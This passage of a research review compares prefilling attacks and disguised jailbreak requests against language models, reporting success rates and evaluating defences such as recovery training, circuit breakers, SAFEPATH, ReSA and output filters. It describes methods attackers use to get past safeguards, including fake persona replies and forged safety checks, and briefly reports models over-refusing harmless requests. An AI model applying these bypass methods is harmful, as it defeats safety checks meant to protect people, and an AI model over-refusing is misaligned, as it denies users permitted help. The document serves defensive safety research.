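Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on inserted text and on its own text, was therefore between about 55% and 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. More explicit questioning raised detection considerably, and the most effective method raised it to 95% for altered reasoning.

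The model often detected an insertion without rejecting it. When the researchers prefilled the start of an answer, Opus 4.5 correctly disowned the text but still followed it in 28% of cases. In another 12%, it moved away from the inserted opinion but accepted the text as its own. Across all models and types of insertion, disowning the text had almost no correlation with moving away from its opinion (0.08).

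An unfamiliar writing style seemed to affect mainly whether models flagged the opening as not their own, while an opinion they didn't hold seemed to affect mainly whether they changed course. Changing course matters more for jailbreaks, since an attacker has no reason to ask the model who wrote the opening.

Brůna and colleagues suggest that prefill awareness could help explain Haiku 4.5's resistance. This is plausible because Haiku was one of four models in the awareness study that detected insertions better than chance. But the preference questions don't show whether Haiku detected the prefills in the jailbreak tests. It could have refused simply because the text was becoming harmful.

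Detection rates were higher but less reliable in more realistic conversations. Opus 4.5 disowned inserted text in 88% of conversations in which an AI assistant had started to behave badly. But the researchers had no comparable examples of Opus itself misbehaving, so they couldn't measure how often it would have disowned its own bad behaviour.

In a test using software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work. The testing software had also accidentally added hidden formatting tags that revealed the source of some messages. Apparent awareness can therefore be a response to failure or stray formatting.

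### A security vendor's much lower rates

Do's test for the security company Trend Micro produced far lower success rates than the test by Brůna and colleagues. The two highest were 15.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8.3% on Claude Sonnet 4. Trend Micro has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells the scanner that Do used, though that alone wouldn't explain the low rates.

Success rates were also low on open-weight models that the company ran on its own servers, where nothing blocked prefilling. They were 3.3% on Qwen3-32B, 3.1% on Gemma 3 4B and 0.7% on Qwen3-30B-Instruct. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis had reached 99% on the smaller Qwen3-8B with three short prefills. A gap that large probably comes more from differences in the tests than from differences in the models.

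Do asked models to write malicious code or reveal their standing instructions, whereas AdvBench covers a much wider range of harmful requests. Some of Do's tasks were also mild. One response counted as a success was a textbook web-vulnerability demonstration that only displays a message. Do gives no success rates for the same tasks without a prefill, so it isn't clear how often the models would have refused them.

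Do's rates are also lower because each one is an average over 14 variants of the attack, including the ones that failed. The 420 attempts per model correspond to 30 requests with 14 variants each, although Do describes two sets of 30 requests, which would have required 840 attempts. If there were 30 requests, the 66 successes on Gemini 2.5 Flash could have come from as few as five of them or from all 30, so the any-strategy rate could be anywhere from 17% to 100%.

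Most successes came from variants that combined a prefill with other techniques. They first told the model that it was an unrestricted assistant or in a debugging mode, then added an invented reply in which it agreed. This persona resembles a role-play disguise, so the results don't isolate the effect of prefilling. Simple prefills worked on some models but did poorly on those with stronger safety training.

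#### Conflicting accounts of OpenAI's models

According to Do, success rates were 1.4% for GPT-4o and 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini, and both models accept prefills through Microsoft's Azure service. But Do lists OpenAI's own service as blocking prefills, and Brůna and colleagues found that OpenAI's interfaces ignored the supplied text.

These accounts are compatible if Azure accepted the request but the model began a new answer, as happens on OpenAI's own service. One of Do's examples suggests this happened. The prefill opened a JSON object, but GPT-4o's reply began a new object with a different label instead of completing the first. A model could also restart this way after reading the prefill, so the example isn't conclusive.

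The variants that worked on the GPT models also suggest that disguise played a part. They presented the harmful request as text to repeat or as a formatting exercise, which a user can do in an ordinary message. The successes may therefore not have depended on prefilling, and the low attack success rates for these models are poor evidence that they resist it.

Do reports testing 11 models, but the results list only ten. Three of the ten had a 0% attack success rate because the service rejected the prefill. An average that included them would reflect the providers' access rules as well as the models' behaviour.

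### Current tests of the strongest hosted models

Anthropic's newest models reject prefills, so the two attacks can't be compared on them through its public interface. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has additional safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available only to approved organisations. The risk from a disguised request therefore also depends on which version an attacker can reach.

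In September 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for the previous generation that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. However, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In longer conversations, it did about as well as Mythos 5.

Safety instructions in the system prompt on Anthropic's consumer website improved the model's responses. Developers who use the API write their own system prompts, so the same disguised request might be more likely to succeed there. The type of access therefore affects disguised requests too, although it rarely rules them out.

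According to SC Media, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, took only a few hours to develop a jailbreak for Fable 5 that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, the testers had extended it to harmful actions involving several steps, but they hadn't completed a long malicious task. The institute warned that these times don't measure how robust Fable 5's safeguards are compared with those of other systems.

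Fable 5 doesn't accept prefills from ordinary users, so jailbreaks of the public service have to work through the prompt or the earlier conversation. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed such a jailbreak shortly after the model's release, but Anthropic said it was not a real one. A separate technique led to US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked that technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic already knew about the technique, so this rate is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new disguise.

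OpenAI also publishes tests of attacks made through the prompt. For GPT-5.2, an older model, it added known jailbreaks to the requests in StrongREJECT. This is a sensible test for a service that ignores prefills, but it can't show whether the underlying model would resist a prefilling attack.

### How much prefilling matters at the frontier

How much prefilling matters depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the best hosted ones in capability, because an attacker can prefill the most capable model available for download.

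A hosted service that rejects prefills protects its newest abilities from prefilling attacks only until an open-weight model has the same abilities. Even then, the attack would fail if that model's developers had found a way to make it resist prefilling. Attackers can, however, send disguised harmful requests to a hosted model from the day it is released.

The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, and an attacker who rents access instead may again face a provider's restrictions. However, according to Do, common software for running open-weight models accepts prefills by default.

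Struppek and colleagues' best prefilling strategy succeeded on 92% of ClearHarm requests with Kimi-K2-Thinking, but that result may not carry over to the newest open-weight models. If a new model had gained the resistance seen in Haiku 4.5 through training alone, prefilling would no longer be an easy attack, even for someone who had downloaded the model. The attacker could still try to edit the weights to remove the refusals.

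## Whether a defence against one attack protects against the other

If disguised requests and prefills exploit the same weakness, a defence against one should also work against the other, so a defence that stops only one would suggest that the weaknesses are at least partly separate. This test is imperfect because a defence can do several things at once, and its training examples often resemble one of the attacks.

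The table gives attack success rates before and after five defences. Fang and colleagues tested recovery training, SafeDecoding and SafeThinker; Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers; and Jeung and colleagues tested SAFEPATH. In every row, the attack that conceals harmful intent is PAIR. The studies used different requests, prefills and judges, so the change within a cell is more informative than a difference between rows.

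| Defence | Model | Prefilling | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 78.8% to 0.6% | 9% to 1% |
| SafeDecoding | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 78.8% to over 80% | 9% to 0% |
| SafeThinker | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 78.8% to 5.5% | 9% to 0% |
| Circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 84.9% to 3.3% | 18.7% to 7.5% |
| Circuit breakers | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 | 95.0% to 4.9% | 69.5% to 23.3% |
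| SAFEPATH | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 26.2% to 18.6% | 66.3% to 27.5% |
| SAFEPATH | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 18.1% to 8.6% | 95.0% to 26.3% |

### Training a model to recover from a bad start

Recovery training, the remedy that Qi and colleagues proposed for shallow alignment, teaches a model to break off a harmful answer and refuse. Fang and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way and tested it on disguises as well as prefills. The training minimises

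$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(y' \mid x')\right]$$

The first term rewards the model for producing a refusal *r* after a harmful request *x* and the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer *h*. In half the examples *k* is zero, so the input is only the request, and in the rest *k* is between 1 and 100. The second term keeps the model's answers *y′* to ordinary requests *x′* close to what they were before. The weight α was 0.2.

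A defence aimed at prefilling also appears to help against attacks that conceal harmful intent. It cut the success rate of prefilling to 0.6%, whether the harmful opening was 10, 20 or 40 tokens long. It also cut the success rate of nested-fiction attacks from 23.0% to 6.6%, and that of a set of attacks taken from *Jailbroken* from 17.8% to 3.8%.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Disguised requests rarely worked on this model before the training, so their success rate had little room to fall. Also, half of the harmful training examples were plain refusals, which alone could have made the model stricter about disguised requests. Training another copy only on plain refusals would show how much the recovery examples contributed.

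The results were very different for SafeDecoding, which blends the model's next-token predictions with those of a safety-trained copy. It cut the success rate of nested-fiction attacks to 0.7% on Llama-3-8B and from 84.8% to 1.3% on Qwen2.5-7B, but 20-token prefills still succeeded more than 80% of the time on Llama. Fang and colleagues attribute this failure to SafeDecoding's reliance on refusal signals at the start of the answer. Strengthening refusals there can help when a request is disguised, but not when a prefill has already supplied the start of the answer.

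SafeThinker combines several defences. A small classifier uses the model's internal state to label each input harmful, benign or uncertain. Harmful inputs get a fixed refusal, and benign ones go to the recovery-trained copy. For uncertain inputs, the software compares the predictions of the original model and the copy at every token, and uses the copy's choice when the two differ too much.

The classifier put most disguised requests in the uncertain group, but prefilled requests ended up in all three groups. Removing the token-by-token comparison therefore raised the success rate of nested fiction to 21.9%, almost its undefended rate. Removing the recovery-trained copy from the benign route raised nested fiction's rate to only 8.6%, but raised the prefilling rates to between 38% and 43%. The full system kept prefilling's success rate below 6% on both Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, and cut PAIR's on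 Qwen from 70% to zero.

### Interrupting a harmful answer

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, act on the model's internal states while it produces harmful text. The researchers trained the model on two sets of examples. For harmful text, they compared the new model's internal state with the original model's and minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\left(0,\ \cos\left(\text{rep}_{\text{original}},\ \text{rep}_{\text{new}}\right)\right)$$

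The cosine is 1 when the two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Driving it to zero removes the internal state the model had used to write the harmful text, so the answer breaks down. A second term penalises any change from the original state for ordinary text and proper refusals.

When Zou and colleagues trained models that already refused well, they often deleted the harmful request from a training example and kept only the harmful answer. The models therefore learned to react to what they were writing, regardless of the prompt. Both attacks lead the model to write a harmful answer, so this defence should work against both.

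Circuit breakers protected against both kinds of attack, but more so against prefilling. They eliminated about 95% of prefilling's successes on each model, compared with two-thirds of PAIR's on Mistral and 60% on Llama. Among other disguises tested on Mistral, TAP-Transfer's success rate fell from 85.8% to 17.5% and translation's from 34.1% to 7.3%. PAIR may remain more effective because it changes the request, so the answers may look less like the harmful text in the circuit breakers' training set.

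Training against one attack gave much narrower protection. Zou and colleagues also tested a Mistral model that other researchers had trained to resist optimised suffixes. Suffixes succeeded against it only 7.8% of the time, but prefilling succeeded 46.9% of the time and PAIR 59.9%.

When Jeung and colleagues adapted circuit breakers to a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they found that the method no longer gave robust protection.

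### Beginning the reasoning with safety

SAFEPATH trains a reasoning model to start its reasoning about a harmful request with an eight-token sentence about considering safety first. The training applies only to that sentence. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took 20 steps and about a minute and a half.

On both models, SAFEPATH reduced PAIR's success rate proportionally more than prefilling's, whereas circuit breakers did the opposite. This is probably because the prefill occupies the start of the reasoning, where the safety sentence would otherwise go. The sentence can still appear later, and on the 8-billion-parameter model it appeared more than eight times per response under PAIR, compared with 1.71 times for plain harmful requests and 0.22 for maths problems. Jeung and colleagues give no count for prefilled reasoning, so it isn't clear whether later repetitions explain the protection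 SAFEPATH did provide against prefilling.

The researchers also trained both models to refuse harmful requests immediately, which is closer to standard safety training. On the 7-billion-parameter model, harmful answers to plain StrongREJECT requests fell from 49.2% to 26.0%, but the success rate of prefilling rose from 26.2% to 32.2%. Prefilling also became more successful on the larger model, rising from 18.1% to 25.7%. The success rate of PAIR barely changed on the smaller model and fell from 95.0% to 88.5% on the larger one.

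Shallow alignment could explain why this training didn't help against prefilling, but not why prefilling worked better than before. Translation attacks also became more successful on both models, so the training may have had side effects unrelated to prefilling.

### Drafting an answer and then checking it

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoned Safety Alignment* that a disguised request can hide a harmful purpose, but the answer will usually reveal it. Their method, ReSA, therefore trains a model to summarise the answer it would give, check that summary against safety policies, and only then answer or refuse. The provider can hide the first two steps from the user.

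With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the StrongREJECT requests, this cut PAIR's success rate from 73.8% to 30.4%, ReNeLLM's from 33.9% to 11.8% and nested fiction's from 47.6% to 0.6%. Adding reinforcement learning brought PAIR's down to 3.2%. Llama Guard judged these answers and had also provided part of the reward during reinforcement learning, so the 3.2% could be too low. But the rate was even lower, at 0.3%, with a separate judge, HarmBench's classifier.

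Cao and colleagues then added a prefill to disguised requests. They ran this test on the version without reinforcement learning.

| Request | ReSA, no prefill | ReSA, with prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| PAIR prompts developed on GPT-4o-mini | 10.2% | 21.7% |
| PAP | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Nested fiction | 0.6% | 2.2% |

The prefill more than doubled the success rate of the PAIR prompts but made little difference elsewhere. But the test was mild, because the added text opened the model's own safety-check section and prompted it to summarise its planned answer, which ReSA had already trained it to do.

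A more determined attacker could prefill a completed safety check that approves the request. Struppek and colleagues' tailored prefill for GPT-OSS-120B worked this way. ReSA's protection depends on the model writing an accurate summary and check, but an attacker who can prefill the answer can write both.

### Matching outputs or internal states

Consistency training teaches a model to behave the same way with and without an attack. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* compares versions of this training that match different parts of the model's behaviour, and trains a separate model for each kind of attack.

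One version matches outputs. For prefilling, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} D_{\text{KL}}\left(p(\cdot \mid x)\ \|\ q(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:t})\right)$$

Here *p* is the original model's prediction for the first token of its answer, and *q* is the new model's prediction after *t* tokens of the prefill. If the original model would have opened with a refusal, the new model learns to start that refusal at any point in the prefill. The new model also received a small amount of ordinary refusal training.

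Another version matches attention, meaning which earlier tokens the model draws on as it reads each token of the request. The two versions had nearly opposite results. The prefilling figures are the percentage points a prefill added to the compliance rate, and the jailbreak figures are success rates averaged over five models.

| Test | Before | Output matching | Attention matching |
|---|---|---|---|
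| Prefilling, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52 points | 0 points | 46 points |
| Prefilling, Gemma 3 27B | 36 points | 0 points | 36 points |
| Jailbreaks, ClearHarm | 35% | 36% | 27% |
| Jailbreaks, JailbreakBench | 23% | 23% | 16% |

Attention matching was very unlikely to work against prefills. As in Kwon's tests, the prefill comes too late to change how the model processes the request, so the training has no difference to correct. A disguise can change that processing because it surrounds or replaces the words of the request.

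The effect on jailbreaks varied widely between models, which the average doesn't show. Attention matching cut the ClearHarm rate from 49% to 24% on Gemma 3 27B but raised it from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which had previously refused almost every request.

These results show that the two attacks call for different training methods, but not whether learning to resist one attack helps with the other. A separate experiment on Gemma 3 27B gives more direct evidence. Output matching trained only on jailbreaks reduced the effect of ClearHarm prefills from 52 points to 34. Oddly, the jailbreaks themselves still succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 49% before, so it is hard to conclude that the training fixed a weakness that both attacks exploit.

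### Filters outside the model

A provider can also run separate software that checks the prompt, the answer or both. A prompt filter should easily catch the request in a prefilling attack, because the attacker hasn't disguised it. A well-disguised request is much harder to catch. IntentionReasoner (2025) tries to detect such requests by examining the purpose of a prompt as well as its wording.

In *AISA*, Song, Xie and Yin (2026) instead look for the request's purpose in the model's internal activity. They train a simple probe on each attention head, one of the many small components that move information between tokens. They keep the 16 most accurate probes and average their scores at the last template token before the answer. A low average has no effect on the model, a high one forces a standard refusal, and one in between makes a refusal more likely.

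Reading the score at the tokens that open the answer helps against prefilling, because nothing the attacker writes afterwards can change it. The software would still have to turn an answer that has already begun into a refusal. The same position could be a weakness against disguised prompts. Chowdhury and colleagues found that successful role-play attacks left very little of the original harm signal at those tokens, while Song and colleagues found that their probes agreed most strongly there when a prompt was harmful. Both findings could be true, because selected heads may keep a signal that has mostly disappeared from the model's overall state.

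An output filter, which checks what the model has produced, should work well against prefilling because both the request and the answer are openly harmful. Cao and colleagues tested one against disguised requests by placing Llama Guard after an undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The success rate of nested fiction fell from 47.6% to 2.2% and that of ReNeLLM from 33.9% to 7.0%, but PAIR still succeeded on 49.2% of requests, down from 73.8%.

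In the PAIR test, Llama Guard was both the filter and the judge. It passed each answer as the filter, when given the disguised prompt, but classified the same answer as harmful as the judge, when given the plain request. The disguise therefore made the filter misjudge the answer, as well as making the model misjudge the request. A prefill on a plain request can't have this effect on the filter, although Cao and colleagues didn't test the filter on prefills.

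Mia and colleagues found that when a model works as an agent, its plans, stored memory and use of other software can remain unsafe even after a filter has blocked the final response.

A person who runs an open-weight model privately can leave out such filters, because they are separate programs. They can also leave out AISA, which doesn't change the model's parameters, and SafeThinker's classifier. Recovery training, circuit breakers, SAFEPATH and ReSA change the parameters, so their protection comes with the downloaded model. Removing it takes further training or weight editing, unless the developer has also released the unprotected version.

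### The cost in refused harmless requests

A model that refused every request would resist both attacks, so researchers also test whether a model still answers harmless requests that sound dangerous, often using a set called XSTest.

ReSA did unusually well on this measure. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrongly refused 6.4% of XSTest's harmless requests before the training, 2.8% after it and 0.8% with reinforcement learning. The training set included about 29,000 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, which probably taught the model not to treat an elaborate story as a sign of harm. Its average scores on maths, programming and general knowledge fell slightly, from 61.9% to 59.8%, and to 57.6% with reinforcement learning.

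STAIR-DPO, another trained defence in the same comparison, blocked many of the disguises but refused 36% of the harmless XSTest requests. Adding Llama Guard as an output filter didn't increase refusals on XSTest.

The wording of a defence can make a large difference. Jeung and colleagues replaced SAFEPATH's sentence with one stating that the request was harmful. On one set of harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers fell from 7.7% to 2.7%, but the score on a maths test fell from 84.0% to 47.6%. In one example, a model trained on a similar sentence, saying the model couldn't answer for safety reasons, declined a currency conversion problem as though it were a request for financial advice.

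The results for the other defences mostly cover ordinary usefulness. Circuit breakers lowered Llama-3-8B's score on a conversation test from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10, and SafeThinker lowered it from 6.56 to 6.39 under a different judge. Such tests contain few requests near the boundary between harmless and harmful, so a model could score well and still refuse a nurse's question about overdoses. Zou and colleagues put XSTest in the training data to limit such refusals, so XSTest would no longer be a fair test of their models.

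### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence often looks stronger when the attacker can't adapt to it. PAIR prompts that Cao and colleagues developed on GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 10.2% of requests against ReSA without reinforcement learning. The rate rose to 30.4% when PAIR could revise its prompts based on ReSA's replies.

Attackers had much less freedom in the prefilling tests. Jeung and colleagues used one general phrase, and Fang and colleagues used harmful openings of fixed lengths, all within the range that recovery training had covered. Yang, Zhao and Li's 500-token prefills would fall well outside that range. The consistency study trained on 23 kinds of prefill and tested on new requests, so it doesn't show what would happen with a new kind of prefill.

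Zou and colleagues did test attackers with deep access to the model. One attack directly adjusted the numbers that represent the input, which no chat user could do. Against models with circuit breakers, it succeeded only 9.6% of the time on Llama-3-8B and 15.7% on Mistral. This suggests the protection doesn't depend on the attacker using familiar text, though this attack differs from one in which a second model revises the prefill after each failure.

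The drop in prefilling's success rate to a few per cent has therefore been tested less thoroughly than the smaller drop in PAIR's. An adaptive prefill, like the one Li, Hu and colleagues ran against six hosted models, would be a fairer counterpart to PAIR. Defences against disguised requests also need harder tests, because human testers have used conversation to break defences that held up well against automated attacks.
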